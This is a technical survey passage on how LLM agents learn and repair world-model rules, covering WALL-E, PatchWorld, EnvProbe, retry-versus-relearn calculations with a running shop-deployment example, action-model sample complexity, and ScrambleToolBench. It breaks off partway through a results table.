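WorldCoder has to describe the whole environment in code. A smaller job is to keep the language model as the predictor and write rules only for its mistakes. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, do this in five steps:

1. A program compares the language model's predictions with what happened.
2. The language model writes new rules that explain the agent's experience.
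3. It revises or discards rules that conflict with that experience.
4. It translates the rules into code.
5. A program tests the rules and deletes those that are wrong or unnecessary.

In the last step, WALL-E first deletes any rule that mispredicts a stored transition. From the rest, it chooses a small set that corrects as many of the language model's wrong predictions as possible, by maximising

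(wrong predictions corrected) − λ × (rules kept)

where λ is small, so that coverage matters more than brevity. Suppose the language model made six wrong predictions. One rule corrects the first four, another corrects the third and fourth, and another corrects the last two. A further rule is true but covers only cases that the model already predicted correctly. WALL-E keeps the rule that corrects four predictions and the one that corrects the last two. The other two rules would lengthen the prompt without improving the predictions.

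When the agent plans, a rule can override the language model's prediction. For example, if there is a rule that mining in Minecraft fails with the wrong tool, the planner receives a prediction of failure, the reason, and a suggested alternative.

Zhou and colleagues tested where the rules helped most in Minecraft:

| Who receives the learned rules | Does the agent use a world model? | Tasks completed | Average rounds of replanning |
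|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | 37% | 35 |
| Nobody | Yes | 38% | 34 |
| Planner | No | 61% | 23 |
| World model | Yes | 69% | 16 |
| Planner and world model | Yes | 67% | 17 |

In WALL-E, adding a world model without learned rules made almost no difference to performance, while just giving the rules to the planner produced most of the gain. The set of rules stopped changing after four rounds of learning. In ALFWorld, WALL-E completed 95% of tasks after six rounds, matching the best earlier method in the comparison.

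WALL-E learns only from whether an action succeeded or failed, so it would miss an unexpected side effect of a successful action, such as contaminating a salad. Its test is also too strict for a noisy environment, because a single network fault would lead it to delete a correct rule that D works. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) adds knowledge graphs and scene graphs, which store relations between things and the layout of a scene. It turns all of this knowledge into code, so the agent can record more than just when an action fails.

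### Facts without a test

An even simpler method is to store knowledge as short sentences. *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) describes LWM-Planner, which asks a language model after each episode for new facts that would have helped it predict rewards. An optional second step removes facts that are redundant or too specific. LWM-Planner then adds the facts to the prompts it uses to propose actions, predict their results and estimate the value of the resulting states. It looks up to about three steps ahead and takes the action with the highest predicted total reward.

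In a text version of the frozen lake game, the agent learns where the holes are by falling into them, which ends the episode. It stores facts such as the hole's coordinates and avoids that hole next time. On a scale where random actions score 0 and LWM-Planner scores 100, a ReAct agent with these facts but no lookahead scored 90 on a small board, while a plain ReAct agent did worse than random.

The evidence is weaker in ALFWorld. The ReAct agent scored lower with facts than without them in two of three environments (22 against 59, and 54 against 64) and higher in the other (68 against 56). LWM-Planner did better on average than both versions, but its uncertainty ranges were wide, at roughly 43 to 53 points either side. The comparison also didn't include an agent that looked ahead without facts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the facts.

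The language model tidies the list by reading the facts, without anything like a regression test, whereas WALL-E runs its rules on stored transitions. A false fact can therefore stay in the prompt as long as it sounds plausible. The facts are mostly beliefs about the state of the environment rather than rules, so a hole's location, for example, is useful only while the board stays the same.

### Testing a patch on unseen cases

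A world model that contained a separate line for every stored transition would pass a regression test on those transitions but could not predict any others. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) guards against this kind of memorisation by testing patches on episodes that the language model did not use to write the original program.

PatchWorld learns from recorded episodes in text environments, where the agent doesn't see the full state. Its program keeps a belief about the state, updates it after each action, predicts the next observation, and corrects the belief when the real observation arrives. For example, it can track the words still possible in Wordle, a word-guessing game.

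The language model can read only a few recorded transitions, so for each type of action, the system looks for some where the action worked and some where it didn't. In the shop, this would mean showing the model both D's success with the search page and its failure with payments. If the model saw only the failure, it might well write Patch A.

The system then runs the program on the separate episodes, called the validation set, and groups its errors by type. The language model receives up to 16 of the most serious errors and writes a complete new version of the program. The system accepts the new version only if it lowers the total error score on the whole validation set, or makes fewer errors with the same score. In one maze example, the program lost track of the surrounding walls whenever something blocked the agent's move, and the repaired version kept track of them.

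Because the score is a total, a patch that breaks one old case can still improve it by fixing several others of similar severity. Scoring this way tolerates more noise than WorldCoder's requirement to fit everything, but an important prediction could get worse while the score improves. The validation set influences which patches are kept, so Bai and colleagues used a third set of episodes for the final results.

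PatchWorld was tested in seven text environments, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Wordle. The agent predicted the results of several candidate actions, and a language model chose among those actions.

| Source of the predictions | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 74.4% |
| Language model | 75.7% |
| WorldCoder, adapted to these environments | 64.4% |
| PatchWorld | 76.4% |

PatchWorld did much better than WorldCoder but only slightly better than an agent without a world model. In ALFWorld it did worse than ReAct, completing 6% of tasks compared with 17.5%. Its clearest advantage over predictions from a language model was that running the program used about 64,000 fewer tokens per task.

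A second version of PatchWorld added a table of observations copied word for word from the training episodes. This raised the overlap between predicted and actual wording from 0.57 to 0.69, but success fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. So a revision that makes predictions look more accurate can make decisions worse. Removing the repair step from this version lowered success further, to 65.0%, and removing the contrasting examples lowered it to 60.0%.

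Repair removed 79% of validation errors with Qwen3-Coder-480B but only 12% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Like WorldCoder, PatchWorld writes deterministic programs, so it can represent uncertainty about a hidden word but not random events, such as a 15% chance that the network fails.

### When a local repair keeps the wrong idea

Repairing an existing program usually takes less work than starting again. In MiniGrid, WorldCoder learned new environments from fewer episodes when it could edit the program from the previous one. If an environment had the same rules but a new goal, WorldCoder needed to change only the reward function. XENON also makes local revisions. It guesses one item's requirements from those of similar items and leaves most of its graph unchanged.

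A series of local repairs can leave a basic mistake in the world model. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, found this in Reacher, a simulated task with a two-part robot arm whose fingertip position depends on the angles of its two joints. WorldCoder, PatchWorld and four similar systems produced programs that moved the fingertip as though it were a free point. Such a program can predict small movements fairly well, and adjusting its parameters improves the fit, but no parameter values make the fingertip's position depend on the joint angles.

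In VisualPatchWorld, a language model writes the form of a law, and a numerical method fits its constants, such as the lengths of the arm's parts. In one call, the language model writes six programs that must each explain the data differently. Once the constants are fitted, the system keeps the program with the smallest error over five-step predictions on separate data. If all six are poor, the language model can draw on a bank of 24 general mechanisms that it wrote before seeing the task. It can also revise the chosen program in up to four further rounds, using a report of where its errors occur and features measured from the data. The table gives success rates in Reacher.

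| World model | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3.5-397B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that nothing changes | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| WorldCoder | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| PatchWorld | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Best of six fitted programs | 16% | 84% | 49% |
| Same, with the bank of mechanisms | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Same, with further revision | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With Qwen3-Coder, none of the first six programs included the joints, so choosing the best of them did not help. An agent has the same problem if it considers only different network error rates when D has stopped working.

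In the shop example, the agent could do the equivalent of writing six programs by asking for several explanations of D's failure before patching anything. The payments service might need approval, the update might have renamed D, or D might now accept only small deployments. If the agent keeps adding exceptions for individual services, it should go back to these alternatives. EvoBelief responds to a counterexample by narrowing the rule, which works better when the original idea is mostly right.

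### What the stored record leaves out

Even a good test on separate data can miss an error if the data don't contain the relevant situation. In two of Bai and Xiong's Reacher runs, the programs had the same law and almost the same constants, but only one included the limit on how far the elbow can bend. The recorded movements rarely reached that limit, so the two programs had nearly the same error on the separate data. Yet removing the limit lowered success to 83%, because the planner chose angles the arm couldn't reach.

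Another task was to move between two rooms. Only 21 of its 892 recorded transitions involved touching the wall, and the revised programs still planned routes through the wall. The language model had written a general program for walls that passed its own tests, but there was too little data to fit that program to this wall.

Rare situations can get too little weight even when they are in the record. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, 87% of recorded contacts were with one part of the block, but turning it required pushes on other sides. Revised programs succeeded 46% of the time when Bai and Xiong measured the average error over all transitions, and 80% when they gave each side equal weight. If 95 of the shop's 100 stored deployments were of the website, a patch could score 95% and still be wrong about every other service. The agent should also check the score for each service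 separately.

VisualPatchWorld's programs are deterministic, and Bai and Xiong tested them only on simulated movement tasks. The method's advantage in fitting lengths and forces would not carry over directly to a rule about who has to approve a deployment.

### Optimism when mistakes can't be undone

WorldCoder's optimism is useful because a failed plan provides information and the agent can try again. Its guarantee depends on the diameter D, which is finite only if the agent can get from every state to every other. If the agent can make an irreversible mistake, D is infinite and the guarantee no longer limits the number of actions.

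After a failure in the experiments, an agent can usually try again in a new episode, but the shop can't be reset. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can't pull it out, but can start another level. LWM-Planner's agent begins again after falling through the ice.

Suppose D has failed, and the language model guesses that D will work if the agent first deletes the old version. This guess meets both of WorldCoder's constraints, because it contradicts no stored transition (the agent has never tried this) and it implies that the goal is reachable. If the agent tries it and D still fails, the agent has a counterexample to the guess, but deleting the old version has left the shop without a working website.

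The agent could limit the danger by applying optimism only to actions it can undo. It could try a new option for D on a copy of the website, but it would treat deleting the old version as harmful until it had a backup or had seen the deletion work safely on the copy. The planner would then need a reliable list of reversible actions. That list is also part of the world model, and the agent should not revise it by optimistic guesses.

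Another drawback of the optimism constraint is that the world model can't represent an impossible task. When no route to the goal exists, WorldCoder still prompts the language model for a program in which one does. Each failed plan then leads to another guess, so a harness that uses this constraint needs a limit on how long to keep guessing.

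## Choosing whether to continue, probe or revise on a limited budget

The shop's agent can estimate whether an update has changed command D, and it can rewrite its rule, but both use calls to the server and it has only a few. After each failure, it must decide whether to use the next call to try D again, run a check, or work out a new rule. It can decide by comparing how many calls each option is likely to take in total.

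### When to stop retrying

Suppose a retry costs one call and relearning costs R calls. Relearning here means working out how to deploy the new version under current conditions, for example by reading D's help page and testing other options. Let p be the probability that D has changed. A retry works only if D is unchanged and the network doesn't fail, which has probability 0.85(1 − p). If it works, the agent saves the R calls it would have spent on relearning. One more retry is therefore better than relearning now when

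1 < 0.85(1 − p)R

The table uses the probabilities worked out earlier for a 2% chance of a change and 15% noise.

| Failures in a row | Probability that D changed | Chance that the next retry works | Expected saving if R = 14 | Expected saving if R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 75% | 10.5 calls | 4.5 calls |
| 2 | 48% | 45% | 6.2 calls | 2.7 calls |
| 3 | 86% | 12% | 1.7 calls | 0.7 calls |
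| 4 | 98% | 2% | 0.3 calls | 0.1 calls |

A retry is worth making while its expected saving is more than the one call it uses. With R = 14, the agent should relearn after four failures, and with R = 6, after three. It only needs to look one retry ahead, because each failure makes the next retry less likely to work, so if one retry isn't worth making, no later one will be.

The agent doesn't need an exact value for R either. It should relearn after three failures if R is from 3 to 8, and after four if R is from 9 to 48. Relearning one failure too early or too late also makes little difference. When R = 14, the agent makes an average of 3.1 more calls after the first failure if it relearns after four failures, 3.2 if it relearns after three or five, and 14 if it relearns right after the first.

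The calculation assumes that relearning always succeeds and uses the same amount of the budget whether or not D has changed. It also relies on the assumptions behind its probabilities, which are that a changed D never works and that network faults are independent.

A fixed budget can force an earlier decision. If relearning takes R = 14 calls and the agent has 16 left after the first failure, it can retry only twice and still have enough calls to relearn. If deploying today matters more than saving calls, the agent should relearn after three failures instead of four. With ten calls left, it can't relearn, so it has to keep retrying or find another route.

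### When a failed retry does damage

So far, a failed retry has cost only the call itself. Suppose instead that each failed attempt takes the website offline, and that the repair costs L calls. A retry is then worth making when

1 + [1 − 0.85(1 − p)]L < 0.85(1 − p)R

The new term is the chance that the retry fails multiplied by the damage. With R = 14, the agent should give up on D sooner as the damage grows:

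| Damage from each failed retry | When to relearn |
|---|---|
| None | After four failures |
| 5 calls | After three failures |
| 20 calls | After two failures |
| 50 calls | After one failure |

The agent doesn't have to believe that a rule is false before it stops acting on it. In the last row, it should relearn even though there is an 88% chance that D hasn't changed and a 75% chance that a retry would work.

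The agent should not retry while there is any real chance of irreversible damage, such as losing the only copy of the customer database. The same limit applies to relearning, because an agent that relearns by running D on the live website risks the same damage.

### What a probe is worth

A probe is worth making only if its result could change the agent's next decision, and only if the expected gain is larger than the cost. Decision theorists call the expected gain the value of information. If C(a) is the cost of choosing action a, and o is the result of the probe, the value is

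min over a of E[C(a)] − E[min over a of E[C(a) | o]]

The first term is the expected loss from the best decision the agent can make now. The second is the expected loss if the agent sees the result before choosing the best decision. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result.

For example, suppose the hosting company publishes an update log that shows for certain whether D has changed. If it has, the agent relearns, and if not, it retries until D works. With R = 14 and no damage from failed retries, the log is worth the following:

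| Failures so far | Expected further cost without the log | Expected further cost with the log | Value of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 calls | 2.7 calls | 0.4 calls |
| 2 | 8.4 calls | 7.3 calls | 1.1 calls |
| 3 | 13.3 calls | 12.2 calls | 1.1 calls |
| 4 | 14.0 calls | 13.7 calls | 0.3 calls |

If reading the log takes one call, it is barely worthwhile after the second or third failure and not worthwhile after the first or fourth. After one failure the agent will probably be right to retry, and after four it will almost certainly be right to relearn, so the log is unlikely to change its decision. The log is also worth little because a retry takes few calls and gives information too. If each failed retry did 20 calls' worth of damage, the log would be worth 3.7 calls after the first failure and 4.9 after the second.

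The value of a probe can depend on whether faults persist. The shop's agent could have sent a harmless command over the same network. If network faults are independent, that command works 85% of the time whether or not D has changed, so the result gives no evidence about D. If a fault persists 80% of the time, the result is informative. After one failure of D, a harmless command that works raises the probability that D has changed from 12% to 37%, and one that fails lowers it to about 2.5%.

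A probe can also make a dangerous test worthwhile. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that D will work if it first deletes the old version. Relearning takes 14 calls. If the agent tries the deletion on the live website and is wrong, it causes an outage that counts as 200 calls and still has to relearn, so the expected total is 1 + 0.3 × (200 + 14), or about 65 calls. Relearning immediately is better than that. But if the agent can first use three calls to try the deletion on a copy of the website, the expected total is 3 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 14, or about 8 calls, assuming the copy behaves like the real website.

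*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) describes the same kind of choice for language-model agents in general. The agent has a prior belief about some hidden fact and can either explore to learn more about it or commit to an answer. Each exploratory action reduces the agent's reward for succeeding.

Judging whether a probe helps requires counting the tokens it uses. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) tests a rule for deciding whether an agent should search for information or answer by thinking. As a probe, the agent first produces two trial answers by thinking. If they agree, which happened 65% of the time, it continues by thinking, and otherwise it searches. Compared with always searching, the rule saved 3,451 tokens per question before counting the 2,210 used by the trial answers, and it lowered the success rate by 1.87 percentage points. If saving a thousand tokens is worth half a percentage point of success,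 the rule did about as well as always searching when the trial answers' tokens are left out, but 1.25 points worse when they are included.

### How EnvProbe chooses what to check

An exact value of information requires probabilities and costs that an agent usually lacks. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a simpler score in a system called EnvProbe. The agent keeps a list of beliefs about the environment, such as where an object is or whether a tool is available. Before each action, EnvProbe gives every belief a priority:

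priority = criticality + dependency + staleness + uncertainty

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- Criticality is how important the belief is to the whole task.
- Dependency is how closely the proposed action relies on it.
- Staleness is the number of steps since the agent last checked it, divided by ten and capped at 1.
- Uncertainty is 1 minus the confidence that the language model reports.

If the highest priority of any belief reaches a threshold and the agent has probes left in its budget, it checks that belief. It learns the true value, corrects its record and replans. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action. Each probe uses one step that could have gone toward the task.

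The shop's agent might score its beliefs like this just before running D:

| Belief | Criticality | Dependency | Staleness | Uncertainty | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login is valid | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| The tests have passed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| The newsletter is scheduled | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the agent would check its login. It is least sure about the newsletter, but being wrong about it wouldn't affect the deployment.

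The score is only a rough substitute for the value of information. A belief matters if it might be wrong and the error would have serious consequences, which suggests multiplying the likelihood of error by its severity. EnvProbe adds them, so a critical belief that the agent has just checked and is certain about can score 2 out of 4, although checking it again would be pointless. The score also doesn't account for how much of the budget a particular probe would use.

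### More accurate beliefs, fewer completed tasks

Song and Cai compared seven policies:

| Policy | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| No-Probe | Nothing |
| Random-Probe | Beliefs chosen at random |
| Periodic-Probe | Beliefs on a fixed schedule |
| Self-Uncertainty | The beliefs that the model reports being least sure of |
| EnvProbe-Simple | The belief with the highest priority, if it reaches the threshold |
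| EnvProbe-Judge | The same, but a second call to the language model can overrule the choice |
| Oracle-Probe | Beliefs that the researchers know to be wrong |

The agents used GPT-4o mini in three simulated environments that kept changing. ToolDAGWorld has tools that depend on one another. The other two are spatial. ObjectStateWorld has objects that move and locks that open or close, and GraphNavWorld has a map whose connections change.

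In ToolDAGWorld, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with EnvProbe-Simple, compared with 31.3% when it checked on a fixed schedule. The agent's accuracy also fell below 60% later, after 7.5 steps instead of 1.7. In the spatial environments, the lead was smaller, at 34.1% against 30.3%.

EnvProbe compares less favourably with an agent that never probes. Song and Cai write in their abstract that EnvProbe substantially improves accuracy over such agents, but in the spatial environments their table lists No-Probe at 38.7%, higher than EnvProbe. The same table has two values for Self-Uncertainty in those environments (35.2% and 30.3%), so the rows may come from different sets of runs. Even Oracle-Probe reached only 36.4% in its comparison with EnvProbe-Judge, so knowing which beliefs were wrong was not enough to keep the whole record accurate.

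Removing terms from the score in ToolDAGWorld shows which ones mattered for accuracy:

| Score | Correct beliefs at the end |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 43.1% |
| Without criticality | 27.1% |
| Without dependency | 31.0% |
| Without staleness | 40.5% |
| Without uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Criticality and dependency only | 49.1% |

Including the model's reported uncertainty in the score therefore made its beliefs less accurate. But the agent completed 20.5% of tasks with all four terms and only 8.2% without uncertainty. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have removed the term and more than halved the success rate. The two measures did not conflict in the spatial environments, where the score with only criticality and dependency did better than the comparison policies on both accuracy and task success.

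Probes can reduce success because they use up steps. Song and Cai derive the limit

P(success) ≤ η(H − P)/K

where H is the total number of steps, P is the number of probes, K is the number of useful actions the task needs, and η is the highest chance that any action is useful. If the task needs 15 useful actions, the agent has 30 steps and η is 0.6, then ten probes limit the chance of success to 80%, and 15 probes limit it to 60%. Good probes can also raise η, so more probing doesn't always hurt.

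This may not explain the result for uncertainty. Removing a term can only lower a belief's priority, so with the same threshold the agent should have probed less often at any given point and had more steps left for the task. The uncertainty term may instead have directed probes to beliefs that mattered for the next action.

Uncertainty alone was a poor guide. In the spatial environments, Self-Uncertainty did no better than a fixed schedule (30.3% against 30.7%). An agent that checks only what it doubts can't find errors it is confident about. If it is confident in 70% of its false beliefs, it can find at most 30% of them, however many probes it has.

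These results don't generalise far. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, and its reported confidence may be less informative than theirs. Every probe returned the true value and took exactly one step, whereas in the shop a help page could be out of date and a check could time out. The agents also had a list of beliefs and a graph of how the task depended on them. Song and Cai report that none of EnvProbe's probes in ToolDAGWorld corrected a false belief. They attribute this to a problem with how they scored beliefs about tools, but it leaves the largest gain in the study without a clear explanation.

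### Assuming first or looking first

An agent can also use fewer probes by acting on a guess and relying on failure to show that the guess was wrong. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of agent. A conservative agent plans only as far as the facts it has observed allow. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the environment rejects an action.

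In one task, the agent knew which of nine rooms contained a coin but not how the rooms were connected. The aggressive agents sometimes received statistics about the layout, for example that one room was west of another 83% of the time. The researchers tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

Both kinds of agent reached the goal about equally often, but the aggressive agents had far more failed attempts, with or without the statistics. By acting on unchecked beliefs, they made about 40% fewer calls to the language model than the conservative agents when the statistics informed those beliefs, but only slightly fewer without the statistics.

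The models also treated the statistics almost as facts. This did little harm in the experiment, because Huang and colleagues had calculated the statistics from the same 100 problems they used for testing. They didn't test what happens when the statistics are wrong, as the shop agent's would be after an update.

They recommend the aggressive approach, acting on assumptions, when the information is reliable and failures are easy to undo, as with a wrong click on a familiar website. They recommend the conservative approach when failures are serious or irreversible, as in a laboratory procedure. They also tested agents that started aggressive and became conservative after a set number of failures. For agents that wrote their own plans, switching reduced failed attempts while using almost as few calls as the aggressive approach. Switching was less reliable for agents that wrote a formal description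 of the problem for a separate planning program. With DeepSeek-Flash, it produced more failures than either approach alone, mainly because the model tracked its current room incorrectly.

### Learning only from successes

The retry calculation used an assumed figure for the effort of relearning. Research on sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs, gives guarantees about this effort for some simple environments. The results depend heavily on whether the learner may fail.

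A cautious learner permits an action only when it is certain to work. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how to build one from records of successful plans. For each action, the learner treats everything that was true every time the action worked as a requirement. Suppose D has worked 20 times, always for the website, on a weekday and after the tests had passed. The learner would then permit D only when all three conditions hold. If a later record shows D working on a Saturday, the learner drops the weekday requirement.

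Every plan the learner produces will work, but it may fail to find a plan when one exists. Stern and Juba prove that it will find one for at least a share 1 − ε of new solvable tasks, with probability 1 − δ, if it has seen at least

(2 ln d)(|A|/ε)(|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

successful plans. |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe the state, and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. With 10 actions, 20 yes-or-no variables, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 4,000 plans are enough. Doubling the number of variables raises this to about 6,700, so the requirement grows slowly with the size of the environment. The formula covers the worst case, and fewer plans may do.

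The proof assumes that actions always have the same effect in the same state, that the learner sees the whole state, and that new tasks resemble the old ones. Someone else also has to supply the successful plans, because the learner never explores. The guarantee holds only while the environment stays the same. If an update changes D, a cautious learner will keep permitting it because it worked before.

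The requirement grows much faster when an action has effects that occur only under certain conditions. An example from Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. The number of examples that guarantees success contains the factor

(2e|F|/n)ⁿ

where |F| is the number of yes-or-no facts that describe the state, n is the largest number of conditions that can jointly trigger an effect, and e is about 2.718. With 20 facts, this factor is about 109 for one condition, 3,000 for two and 48,000 for three. They also prove that no cautious learner can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. But in most of the standard planning problems they tested, a few recorded plans were enough to learn the correct rules.

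A learner that chooses its own experiments may need less data. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a system that explores where its model is uncertain. The system used data more efficiently than earlier methods in tests that included a real robot arm.

### Learning by failing

An optimistic learner assumes that an action will work until a failure rules this out. WorldCoder, which requires its program to predict that the goal is reachable, learns this way. *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning*, by Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, gives conditions under which the number of faulty plans such a learner makes is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

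The proof requires that the learner never wrongly rules out an action that works. The learner will eventually try an action it wrongly permits, fail and correct the mistake, but it will never try an action it has ruled out, so it can't discover that the action works. A permanent rule against D would create this problem.

Optimism works badly when success requires many conditions at once. Suppose an action depends on 20 switches and works for only one of the 1,048,576 ways to set them. An optimistic learner may have to try nearly all of them, which Mehta and colleagues compare to guessing an unknown password. A cautious learner that sees one successful example knows a safe setting. If the action instead works for every setting but one, an optimistic learner makes at most one mistake, while a learner that acts only when certain may decline to act a huge number of times.

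The password problem helps explain an earlier result by Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*. They proved that an agent can't, in general, efficiently learn actions described by a list of requirements and a list of effects from its own experience. It can learn them efficiently if each action has only a few requirements, or if a teacher demonstrates solutions on request. For the shop's agent, one recorded example of a successful deployment after the update could be more useful than many failed guesses.

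A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't limit how harmful each one is or when it happens. In a related paper, *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, Mehta and colleagues note that even a polynomial number of mistakes may be too many for an agent learning to fly a real helicopter. They also analyse a learner that designs its own experiments by planning to reach states where its model allows two different outcomes for the same action. The guarantee for this learner assumes that it can always return to where it was, so it doesn't cover irreversible tests. Both this guarantee and the limit on mistakes assume a deterministic environment, unlike the shop's network, where a correct command can fail.

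### Keeping a cautious and an optimistic model

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) treats the cautious and optimistic models as the two ends of a range that contains every model consistent with the data. An action that both models permit is safe, and one that both forbid won't work. If only the optimistic model permits an action, the outcome is uncertain, so trying it will provide information.

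*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) describes NOAM, a system that uses this difference to decide what to do. For each problem, NOAM first looks for a plan using the cautious model. If it finds none, it tries the optimistic model. If that fails too, it explores, preferring actions whose outcome can't be determined from the two models. The next table shows how often each model solved new problems after 80 rounds of training, in three of the nine environments tested.

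| Environment | Solved with the cautious model | Solved with the optimistic model | Optimistic plans that failed when carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog (deliveries by truck) | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Satellite (scheduling observations) | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Pogo (crafting a pogo stick in Minecraft) | 81% | 24% | 76% |

The cautious model never produced a plan that failed when carried out. When it didn't solve a problem, it either found no plan or ran out of time. The optimistic model did much better in Driverlog and Satellite, but in Pogo three-quarters of its plans failed. So neither model is better in general, and an agent in a new environment won't know in advance which will do better there.

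Trying the cautious model first limits what the agent learns, because a plan that is certain to work provides no new information about when its actions are allowed. During training, a version of NOAM that used only the optimistic model solved more problems than the full system in both Satellite (44% against 40%) and Rovers (66% against 56%). Mordoch and colleagues attribute this to what it learned from riskier plans. But failures did little harm in these simulations, because a failed action left the state unchanged and NOAM could make up to 50,000 failed attempts while exploring a single problem.

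## How efficiently agents recover when the rules change

When an update changes a tool, an agent can use what it already knows to work out what changed, or it can try everything again until something works. Either approach may finish the task, but the second usually takes many more actions. ScrambleToolBench (Toh et al., August 2026) measures the difference by changing the tools between tasks and counting the agent's actions.

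### Tools with meaningless names

The environment simulates a computer with 28 tools for jobs such as reading a file, looking up a domain or decoding text. Each tool has a random name, such as fn_3d8a, and meaningless labels for its arguments and output fields. If the agent calls a tool with the wrong arguments, an error message lists the ones the tool expects. The agent has to infer the rest from the tool's output.

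In each episode, the agent gets five tasks in a row, such as finding an encrypted file and decrypting it. Every task requires four tools and a submitted answer, so an agent that already knew the tools could finish in five of the 100 actions allowed per task. In the basic version, the names stay the same for the whole episode, so the agent can reuse what it learned in earlier tasks.

Toh and colleagues then add three complications:

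- With drift, the environment reassigns seven of the 28 names between tasks, so that each of the seven runs a different tool.
- With timeouts, a valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout message. The failed call doesn't count toward the limit.
- With time windows, a particular call in some tasks starts a countdown, and the agent must submit its answer within ten actions. Otherwise the environment resets and generates new values.

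They tested 15 models on 20 episodes of each version. The table covers the six models that did best with hidden names and gives the percentage of episodes in which each model solved all five tasks. Each episode counts for five percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary names | Hidden names | Hidden names + drift | Hidden names + timeouts | Hidden names + windows | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
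| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95% | 55% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 93% | 32% | 23% | 26% | 19% | 3% |

Two-thirds of the fall from 93% to 3% that Toh and colleagues report comes from hiding the names, before anything has changed. Adding drift alone lowers the average by a further nine points. In their introduction, however, they attribute the fall to drift and temporary failures.

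That average understates the harm drift does to a capable model. Nine of the 15 models, including GPT-5.4, completed at most 10% of episodes with hidden names, so drift could not lower their scores much. Among the six models in the table, drift lowered the average from 77% to 57%.

The strongest models coped fairly well with each complication separately but not with all three. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with drift alone and none with all three combined, although it solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. The time windows may explain this, because an agent that needs 30 actions to find a moved tool can find it within a limit of 100 but not within a countdown of ten. Toh and colleagues did not test the complications in pairs, so we can't be sure.

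### Cycle tracing

An agent that has identified all the tools can recover from drift with very few calls, using a method that Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing. Here is a small example with four names:

| Name | Tool before the change | Tool after the change |
|---|---|---|
| fn_a | Read a file | Ping a host |
| fn_b | Look up a domain | Read a file |
| fn_c | List a folder | Look up a domain |
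| fn_d | Ping a host | List a folder |

The agent knows only the first two columns, and it wants to read a file. It proceeds as follows:

1. It calls fn_a, which pings a host. According to its notes, the ping tool used to be fn_d.
2. It calls fn_d, which lists a folder. That tool used to be fn_c.
3. It calls fn_c, which looks up a domain. That tool used to be fn_b.
4. It calls fn_b, which reads the file.

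When the agent calls a name and reaches the wrong tool, it next tries that tool's old name. For example, if fn_a now runs the ping tool, which used to be at fn_d, then fn_d must have changed too. The agent repeats this until it finds the missing tool, correcting its notes along the way. It doesn't need to know how many names have changed.

In ScrambleToolBench, each change moves seven tools around a single loop like this one, so tracing the loop takes at most seven calls. The last call does the job the agent needed anyway, so at most six are extra.

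Often the agent needs no extra calls at all, because none of its four tools has moved. The chance of this is

(21/28) × (20/27) × (19/26) × (18/25) ≈ 0.292

Otherwise the agent traces the loop once, which reveals all seven changes, so one trace is enough even if it needs several of the moved tools. The expected number of extra calls per task is therefore (1 − 0.292) × 6, or about 4.25. Trying the other names at random would take an average of 14 extra calls to find one moved tool.

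Because tracing makes relearning cheaper, an agent that can use it should also stop retrying sooner, as in the earlier calculation for the shop.

The figure of 4.25 depends on the favourable assumption that the agent's notes are complete and up to date before the change. But an agent that doesn't need any of the moved tools won't notice the change and will carry outdated notes into the next task. Toh and colleagues also assume that one reply is enough to identify a tool, but several tools take the same kinds of arguments, so an error message might sometimes fit more than one of them.

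### How many actions the agents used

In the episodes it completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 80.8 actions without drift and 152.4 with it. Four rounds of cycle tracing, one for each change, would have added only about 17 actions. The next table gives the average number of actions for each task, including attempts that ran out of actions. Both models were set to high reasoning effort.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no drift | Gemini 3.1 Pro, drift | Claude Sonnet 5, no drift | Claude Sonnet 5, drift |
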